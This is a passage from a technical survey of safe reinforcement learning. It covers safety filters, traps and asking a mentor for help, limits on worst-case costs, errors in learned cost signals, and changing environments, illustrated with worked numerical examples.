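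Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argue that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever without any chance of failure. A perfect filter $\phi$ changes an action only if it could take the agent out of $\Omega^*$. Their theorem assumes that:

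- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time;
- every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$;
- the environment and the reward function do not change, and rewards are bounded.

Training is then safe with any learning algorithm. If the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails. The proof rests on the fact that the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. Choosing any action and then filtering it therefore gives the same options as choosing a safe action directly:

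$$\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state after the action that the agent actually carries out.

This means filtering need not lower the best achievable return, but it can still slow learning. The extended version of the paper (2025) notes that the learning algorithm must still meet its usual conditions for convergence in the filtered environment, such as trying enough different actions. Action aliasing can slow this convergence. Markgraf and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

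The theorem also doesn't cover filters that are stricter than necessary, such as the barrier in the braking example. At 3 m from the wall, that barrier forbids any acceleration, although the robot could speed up briefly and still stop in time. A larger $\alpha$ would permit this but leave less room for errors in the model. And the theorem doesn't help if the safe set itself is small. When the shortcut carries any risk, the best policy that never fails avoids it, and so will a robot with a perfect filter.

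Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed goal among four fixed pillars. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop without a violation.

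The simulation-based filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The filter based on a neural estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC, a standard algorithm. With either filter, final returns were at least as high as for CPO and unfiltered SAC. On the Circle task, the simulation-based filter also led to much faster learning and a higher return than unfiltered SAC, probably because the car wasted less time on actions that would have driven it into the wall.

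The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps according to the extended version, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks themselves. The fallback policy also had to learn to avoid collisions, so the experiment moves the dangerous part of learning to an earlier stage instead of removing it. This is reasonable in a simulator, and one fallback policy can serve many tasks in the same environment. But a warehouse owner would need an accurate simulator both to train the fallback policy and to check every proposed action.

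### Removing the filter after training

Running a filter on a real robot takes computing power and accurate measurements of the robot's surroundings. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter actions only during training in simulation, and try to teach the policy to manage without the filter. They add a term to the reward:

$$\min\big(p^\top u_{\text{prop}} - q,\; 0\big) + \exp\Big(-\frac{\|u_{\text{prop}}-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) - 1,$$

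where $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered action and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty for a correction grows. The term is zero if the proposal already satisfies the barrier condition and negative otherwise.

They first tested this on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
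|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a policy that had never had one. The extra reward accounts for most of the improvement. Training with both the filter and the extra reward, rather than the reward alone, raised the success rate without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference grew to 4.1 points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement. Even for the policy trained with both, removing the filter increased the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

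Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran it on the real machine without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not do. They did not report failure rates for the real robot.

No formal safety guarantee remains once the filter is gone. Their theorem covers a safe controller in a simplified model, where the robot is a point that can change its velocity instantly. If the controller acts every $\Delta t$ seconds, then after $k$ steps

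$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t}.$$

The last term covers errors caused by acting at intervals, and it approaches zero as the intervals shrink. The theorem doesn't apply to the unfiltered network, which may output an action that violates the barrier condition. The filter's guarantee therefore covered only a simulated robot, and the real robot's safety depended on what the policy had learned.

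A guarantee can sometimes carry over from a simplified model to the real system. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems such as drones, where a policy commands a tilt angle and a separate controller tries to follow it. If the policy is safe with probability $1-\delta$ in a model where the drone tilts instantly, then the real drone is safe with probability at least

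$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\kappa}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, $\kappa$ is the share of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ measures how much each change of command adds to the error. $D$ bounds the total change in commands over the flight, and $L$ measures how strongly tilt errors affect the drone's movement. With $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.9$, $e_0 = 0.01$ and $\beta D = 0.04$, the guaranteed probability falls from 99% to 94%. If the flight is ten times as long and the commands keep changing at the same rate, it falls to 58%, even if the policy is 99% safe in the simplified model.

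## Irreversible mistakes and the need for outside help

Most of the methods so far assume that the robot can start again at the dock, however badly a trip ends. Suppose instead that the robot is at a fork between two one-way ramps. It has never tried either ramp, and they look the same from the fork. One leads to the main floor, where the robot earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs. The other leads to a pit that it can never leave, where it earns no reward.

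### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learner can guarantee a high reward here. The pit may be on the left or the right, and in one of these two cases any learner has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly, as with the two untried routes in the section on cost limits. But here a single wrong choice loses all later rewards, so over $T$ steps the expected regret in that case is at least $(T-1)/2$, even if the choice of ramp doesn't reduce the reward on the first step. A longer run doesn't help, because the learner can only tell the ramps apart by taking one, which is irreversible. Waiting at the fork avoids the pit but earns no reward.

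*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like the pit a trap. Many standard guarantees ignore traps because they assume the agent is reset after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position. No action helps a robot stuck in the pit, so by that measure anything it does is optimal. Kosoy notes that an algorithm with such a guarantee for a general enough class of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters.

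Plaut and colleagues divide approaches to irreversible mistakes into three groups. A designer can assume that every error is recoverable, supply prior knowledge (such as the known safe policy that some cost-limit algorithms require), or let the agent ask a mentor for help.

### Keeping a way back

An early approach, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, uses prior knowledge to keep errors recoverable. The agent starts with a belief about the terrain and explores only where it can probably get back. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time, when it is in state $s_{\text{recall}}$. An exploration policy is safe if there is a single return policy such that

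$$\Pr\big(\text{the return policy reaches home from } s_{\text{recall}}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the terrain. The return policy must be the same for every terrain the agent considers possible. If the way home is on the left in one possible terrain and on the right in another, the agent knows that a way home exists but could still go in the wrong direction.

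Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans with average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. In one grid-world example, this makes a 20% risk of being stranded count as 40%.

The approach was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. An unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater. When the rover was required to have a 98% probability of being able to return, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and when the requirement was 70%, it learned about eleven times as much. The published algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it replans, so the 98% applies to each plan separately and the risks can add up over a mission.

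At the fork, this rule forbids both ramps, because neither offers a way back. The robot stays out of the pit but also never reaches the main floor. Turchetta and colleagues' rover, which needed a certified path back, would have the same problem.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy lets the agent delegate. In each round it either acts itself or lets an advisor act, and it then observes the advisor's action and the result. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

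- it never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run;
- it takes a best long-run action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. From time to time, it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps; otherwise, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

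Suppose the robot has two hypotheses: the left ramp is good and the advisor takes it, or the right ramp is good and the advisor takes that one. Whichever ramp the robot prefers, the advisor would never take it if the other hypothesis were true. The robot therefore delegates to the advisor, and seeing the advisor go left once is enough to rule out the second hypothesis.

The agent can also outperform its advisor. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns which actions are best. When rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, the agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power.

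The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring a constant, the regret bound falls below the largest possible loss only for horizons of more than 32 million steps. The first condition on the advisor is also strict. The agent treats an action as safe if the advisor has *any* chance of taking it, so an advisor who makes a fatal slip once in a million decisions could lead the agent to make that slip part of its policy.

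### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite list. Their agent considers a countably infinite set of world-models, which may depend on the whole history. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current probability and keep the most probable ones until together they account for more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%.
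2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculate what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. Defer to the mentor if that amount exceeds the worst-case value from the second step by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

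At the fork, each ramp leads to the pit in some plausible model, so the worst-case value is zero and the agent defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. If $\mu$ is the true environment and $w(\mu)$ its initial probability, then with probability at least

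$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Only the mentor can do that.

The proof uses an imaginary world $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the probability of $\mu_E$ stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true world's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

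This covers harms that nobody has thought to specify, which a cost signal cannot do. The mentor only has to avoid danger, not recognize it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, keeping the failure probability to 5% requires $\beta$ to be within $5\times10^{-11}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

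The theorem restricts useful novelties as much as harmful ones. "The robot enters the gap between the racks" is a simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not take this shortcut before the mentor does. Once the mentor has taken it, the theorem no longer limits how often the robot does. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a coin, although heads earns twice as much. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time.

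The agent is an idealization, computable only with very simple sets of models, and the performance results give no rate of convergence. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) provides a rate with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its agent believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible. Suppose $L = 100$ and the agent has learned to expect 0.9 per step. A new scheme could raise this by at most 0.1, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving −100 instead is enough to cancel the gain.

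The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, to learn from what the mentor does. It matches or outperforms the best of its mentors on all but slightly more than order $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. As before, the agent itself is never the first to cause a simple unprecedented event, and the new safety bound does not depend on the environment's complexity.

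However, the mentors must act often. After $t$ steps, the agent starts a random handover with probability $t^{-1/3}$ per step, and each handover lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion. The design also relies on a universal prior, which no computer can evaluate exactly.

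### Asking in unfamiliar states

Another approach replaces beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of distance between states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that wants to maximize its chance of getting through $T$ rounds without a catastrophe. The learner never observes the risk of an action and learns only from the mentor's answers. They assume that what the mentor would do in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

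$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

This assumption, which they call local generalization, isn't enough by itself. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and each section has its own safe action. With $L=1$, the wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000, while the mentor faces no risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows.

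The construction works because the mentor's policy is arbitrarily complicated. If the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, a learner can succeed by combining two rules. First, it predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm, which it updates by asking the mentor at random times. Second, it asks whenever the current state is unfamiliar, meaning further than $\varepsilon$ from every state where this second rule made it ask and the mentor took the action the learner now predicts. The prediction algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps the risk of each one below $L\varepsilon$.

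The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this method to decision processes with traps. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state, so an agent in the pit gets no credit for making the best of it. Suppose one number describes the state, $L = 1$ and the agent runs for 100 million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof works as follows:

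- The agent asks about a million questions at random times, which limits it to about 100 mistakes.
- With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. The total is about 1%.
- Such a departure could cost all the remaining reward, up to 100 million, so the expected regret is at most about one million, or 1% of the maximum.

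For states with $n$ dimensions, the regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Divided by $T$, they shrink only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

The dependence on dimension comes from the distance rule. To have a familiar state within $\varepsilon$ of every point, the agent needs about $1/\varepsilon$ questions on a line, $1/\varepsilon^2$ on a square and $1/\varepsilon^n$ in $n$ dimensions. The table shows when the agent needs to ask on only 1% of steps, again without constants. In each case $\varepsilon$ is then 0.0001:

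| Dimensions of the state | Questions needed to cover the space | Total steps until the agent asks on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| 2 | $10^8$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | $10^{40}$ | $10^{44}$ |

At one step per second, this takes about three years in one dimension and 32,000 years in two. A simple mentor policy doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still has to establish that each region is familiar. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a log of earlier decisions could replace many of the questions. Kosoy avoids the exponential growth by assuming finitely many states and hypotheses, but in practice an agent with continuous sensor readings never sees exactly the same state twice.

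The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would fall into the pit 5% of the time, an agent that matches the mentor may do so too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their model also assumes that the agent receives an answer before it acts, however long the mentor takes. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 10 metres while a supervisor thinks for five seconds, so it needs a safe way to stop and wait.

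### Can an agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The distance measure has to reflect what matters for safety. Two positions on either side of the pit's edge may be only 1 cm apart. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, $L$ is at least 100 per metre, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $L$. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description of the state would place the two positions far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or $L$, but it needs exact distances to the states it has asked about. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

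In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well current detectors work. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. They then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places, where it could ask for help from a second agent trained on such levels.

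Getting help improved the results, but five detectors based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly triggered requests too late. The agent usually ran past the coin and asked for help only when it reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better, and two detectors that flagged unusual observations did about as well as random asking.

The reason seems to be that the agent's internal representation of the game left out the coin, which had never mattered during training. Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the test levels to learn when to ask for help. The system that saw the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that received only the first agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent.

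This example shows how a similarity measure built from what an agent has learned can fail, though it covers only one game and one training algorithm, and missing a coin is not a catastrophe. If the warehouse robot has trained only on dry floors, its internal representation may not distinguish wet from dry, and a wet floor would then look familiar.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner in this situation. In each round it sees an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well at a known input, the origin, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results for this setting.

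**The need for caution.** Suppose inputs are occasionally so far from the origin that their average distance from it is infinite, and the reward for committing is $1-L\|x\|$. A learner that commits in the first round whatever the input then has infinite expected regret in that round. Many standard algorithms fail here because they begin by trying every option once.

**The limits of caution.** Suppose the learner has 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000 and $L=1$. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the learner has no evidence about which until it commits. Committing even once risks losing 999, while never committing risks missing a total reward of 1,000. If both cases are equally likely, the learner's expected regret is at least about 500. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the distances do too, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear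 regret. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a third option, abstention, which avoids disaster but gives up the reward.

Their algorithm succeeds between these extremes. It abstains whenever an input is more than $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that doing so is harmful. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, average regret falls to zero as $T$ grows, because inputs outside the region become rare.

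The learner still makes harmful mistakes inside the region. With a million rounds and $L=1$, a single commitment could lose about 13, which Liaw and Plaut accept as bad but not catastrophic. The exponential dependence on dimension also returns, because the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. With two-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants, it takes about $10^{20}$ rounds for the main term of the bound to fall below the largest possible loss from never acting.

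Abstaining must also be harmless at every moment. A robot can safely abstain while waiting at the dock, but doing nothing may be unsafe when it is in the path of a moving forklift.

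## What the guarantees leave out

A learner that knows too little can fall into a trap, but harm can also occur even when every assumption of a safety theorem holds. Suppose one robot scuffs a parcel on every trip, at a cost of 0.1. Another does no damage on 999 trips in 1,000 but knocks down a rack on the other, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so any limit on expected cost that allows one also allows the other.

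Most theorems on cost limits, including that of Vignola and colleagues, bound only this expectation, not the cost of a single trip.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

One remedy is to limit the probability of an expensive trip. If $C$ is the total cost of a trip, a value-at-risk constraint requires

$$\Pr(C \ge \rho) \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\rho = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the robot that brings down racks passes because its cost exceeds 10 on only 0.1% of trips, and it would still pass if each rack cost a million. The *conditional* value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst 5% of trips, depends on the size of the damage. It is 2 for this robot and 0.1 for the one that scuffs parcels.

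A learner that records only whether each trip exceeded the threshold gets no useful signal until one does. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, also called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, any cost with a mean below $\rho$ satisfies

$$\Pr(C \ge \rho) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\rho-\mu)^2}.$$

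Their algorithm modifies CPO to try to keep the right-hand side at or below $\varepsilon$. For the robot that brings down racks, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma^2$ is about 10, so the right-hand side is about 9% and the robot fails the test at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The true probability is 0.1%, so the test is much stricter than the constraint it replaces. The strictness is useful here because the test result depends on the size of the disaster.

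The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. The algorithm therefore adds the running total $y$ to the state. Ignoring discounting, a further cost $c$ raises the square by $c^2 + 2yc$. For example, if the robot has already incurred a cost of 3 and now incurs 2, the square rises by 16, from 9 to 25. When the mean is above $\rho$, raising it further would make the test easier to pass, because $(\rho-\mu)^2$ would also increase. The algorithm then limits the mean until it is below $\rho$ again.

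In one experiment, an agent crossed a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. A tile of deep snow always cost 2. An ice tile cost 0.5, plus 10 if the agent slipped, which happened 10% of the time. The agent had to keep the probability of a total cost of 15 or more to at most 5%. On a route of six tiles, snow costs exactly 12, while ice costs 9 on average but at least 23 on 11% of trips. CPO with a limit on expected cost chose the ice route. CPPO, which limits the conditional value at risk, met the limit on average but still had violations. Only the new method used snow tiles for the whole route.

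In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to run fast without emptying its battery on more than 10% of trips. When the battery was large enough for the starting policy to be safe, the new method never emptied it, while CPO and CPPO sometimes did.

This caution reduces reward. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, average energy use has to stay three standard deviations below the battery's capacity. If the designer knew that energy use was normally distributed, 1.3 would be enough. With a capacity of 500 units and a standard deviation of 50, the robot can average at most 350 units instead of 436.

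Tangri and Calliess also prove a worst-case bound on violations, but it contains the same factor that makes CPO's bound meaningless at the usual settings. It also assumes exact means and variances, but a batch of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no fallen rack, in which case the estimated variance is zero. Energy use varies from trip to trip, so ordinary trips provide information about extreme ones, but trips on which the rack stays up provide no such information about falls.

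As the first section explained, a limit on expected cost can cap the probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and flying robots, assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, so the probability of having any is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, that probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. The condition can be stricter than necessary. For example, a drone that spends ten steps outside its safe area on one flight in a hundred has a 1% probability of failure per flight, but it doesn't meet the condition for $\delta = 0.05$ because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1.

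Total cost also doesn't show how unsafe steps are spread over an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. One has eight unsafe steps in a row and goes deep into a forbidden area. The other has at most three in a row and stays near the edge, where the agent learns more about the boundary. Their metric divides the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch and averages these over batches. In episodes of 50 steps, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. They calculate the metric separately for each third of training so that later safe behaviour doesn't mask a dangerous start. However, the metric doesn't account for how much each unsafe step costs, so a rack that falls in a single step would barely raise the score.

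### Errors in the cost signal

All these limits apply to the cost as the agent measures it. Suppose the warehouse robot detects collisions only with its front bumper, but scrapes only its sides when it takes the shortcut between the racks. The shortcut's measured collision rate is then zero, so an algorithm proven never to violate the limit can take it on every trip, at ten times the permitted collision rate, and the proof is still correct. Learning makes such errors worse, because the limit rules out risky routes only when the robot can detect their collisions.

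*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested several kinds of error on a planner that samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. A simulated agent had to go around a forbidden disk to reach a goal without leaving a square workspace. It reached the goal safely both when it knew its exact distances from the two boundaries and when a neural network predicted them. When the network had been trained only on the area to the left of the disk, or when the distances were noisy, the agent treated safe areas as unsafe and stopped short of the goal.

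An error in the agent's model of its own movement was more dangerous than errors in distance. With exact distances but an 80% error in speed, the agent planned a safe path, then clipped the disk and occasionally left the workspace. Distance errors caused neither problem in this experiment, but it did not include a sensor that consistently overstates distances. Such a sensor could easily cause collisions.

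When people's judgements replace a sensor, the learned cost may be systematically too low. The standard Bradley–Terry model learns costs from comparisons between pairs of episodes. Suppose nine trips in ten cost 1, the tenth costs 100, and the limit on the average cost is 5. The true average is 10.9. A learned cost function that gives the bad trip a cost of 10 still ranks every pair correctly, but it lowers the average to 1.9, so the policy looks safe.

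Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that such underestimates are to be expected. Real costs often include a few very large values, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to run into more trouble. The standard model, however, tends to learn a symmetric distribution. Their method also uses labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe, and pushes the cost of unsafe episodes a set distance above the limit. They prove that unsafe episodes then receive higher costs than they would after the same amount of ordinary training. They do not prove that these costs are high enough, and the designer still has to choose the distance.

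The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) tends to overestimate cost. An evaluator labels short segments of behaviour, and the method treats every step in an unsafe segment as evidence of danger. A correctly labelled safe segment contains no unsafe steps, so the method learns to give unsafe steps the full cost. Some harmless steps also receive the full cost. If the labels are correct and there are enough examples of the actions the robot might take, the learned cost is never below the true cost, and any policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true one. The overestimate can make the robot too cautious. For example, if most of the segments that include an approach to the gap end in a collision, the method classifies the approach as unsafe.

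### Changes after certification

In the braking example, SafeOpt certified a speed of 1.64 m/s, at which the robot stops 13 cm short of a pallet. If the brakes then lose a fifth of their power, the robot needs 84 cm to stop instead of 67 and hits the pallet. The Gaussian process's error band does not widen to reflect this change, because with a fixed kernel its width depends on where the robot took measurements, not on whether they are still accurate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the stale data problem. It can affect even a model that was well calibrated when the robot collected the data.

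Iten and colleagues derive a corrected band by adding the total change in the dynamics since the oldest data still in use, multiplied by a factor that grows with the amount of data. With a noise level of 0.1, ten episodes of data and an information measure $\gamma$ of 5, this factor is about 1,400, so even a tiny change can make the band too wide to be useful. Discarding old data reduces the added term but widens the rest of the band. The designer also needs to know how fast the system can change. In a simulation of a pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, learners that discarded old data recovered, while one that kept all its data did not. They studied reward rather than safety, but SOOPER's safety theorem relies on the same kind of band.

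Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured how safety suffers when conditions change. In one benchmark, a simulated robot arm went through a sequence of household tasks twice and had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. This rule stayed the same throughout, but CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from a tap to a button, and again when it returned to the button.

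| Method | Tasks completed | Average total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 89% | 112,000 |
| CPO | 85% | 69,000 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 12% | 56,000 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1% | 18,000 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,000 |

Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues' own method, subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks. It avoided the jumps in violations but completed few tasks. It did better with a running robot that repeatedly lost a leg and got it back, where it had a lower total cost than CPO and a slightly higher return. The costs in the table are rough, because the standard deviation exceeds the average for every method except Safe EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that no existing method solves the problem, even though they assumed the agent knows when its task changes.

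When costs and rewards change during training, a learner also can't always stay within a cost limit and earn close to the most reward possible within it. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.5 per trip over 1,000 trips, and a safe route always costs 0.5 and earns nothing. A risky route costs 1 and earns 1 for the first 500 trips. After that it earns nothing, and its cost either drops to 0 or stays at 1. If the cost drops to 0, always taking the risky route would have met the limit and earned 500, so a learner that took the safe route early has lost a lot of reward. If the cost stays at 1, each early risky trip exceeded the limit by 0.5, and no later trip can offset the excess. The learner can't tell which case it is in until trip 501.

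If constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can make both the average regret and the average violation shrink to zero when regret is measured against the best policy that meets the limits on average over the whole period. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) attribute this general result to Mannor and colleagues (2009) in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*.

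Recent algorithms avoid this obstacle with a weaker guarantee. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) compares the learner only with policies that meet the limit in every episode. In the example, this excludes the risky route, so the missed 500 no longer counts as regret. Both regret and cumulative violation then grow only as $\sqrt K$, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily. These bounds require that the transition probabilities stay the same and that, after each episode, the learner observes the rewards and costs of all actions, including those it did not take.

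The method of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues needs only the rewards and costs of the actions taken. Its total violation also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, although safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. In return, it guarantees only a fraction $m/(1+m)$ of the best reward achievable without any constraints, where $m$ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limits in the worst case. With a margin of 0.25, the guaranteed fraction is one fifth.

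A third approach gives a guarantee that weakens gradually as the environment changes more. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds both regret and constraint violations, without letting safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. Over $T$ episodes, the bounds are of order $\sqrt T + C$, where $C$ measures how much the environment changes. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 episodes a $C$ of 100 doubles the bound, while a $C$ of 10,000 makes it meaningless because it exceeds the number of episodes.

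None of these results guarantees that every episode stays within the limit. A learner that discovers a new cost only after the episode cannot reliably avoid exceeding the limit the first time, unless it already has a policy that is safe under every possible cost.

Predicting how conditions will change would help. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which forecasts future conditions and tightens its constraints if conditions may change faster than the agent can adapt. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it had fewer violations than methods with fixed constraints. However, it read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and its safety properties hold only if the forecasts are accurate, change is limited and at least one safe action is available at every step.

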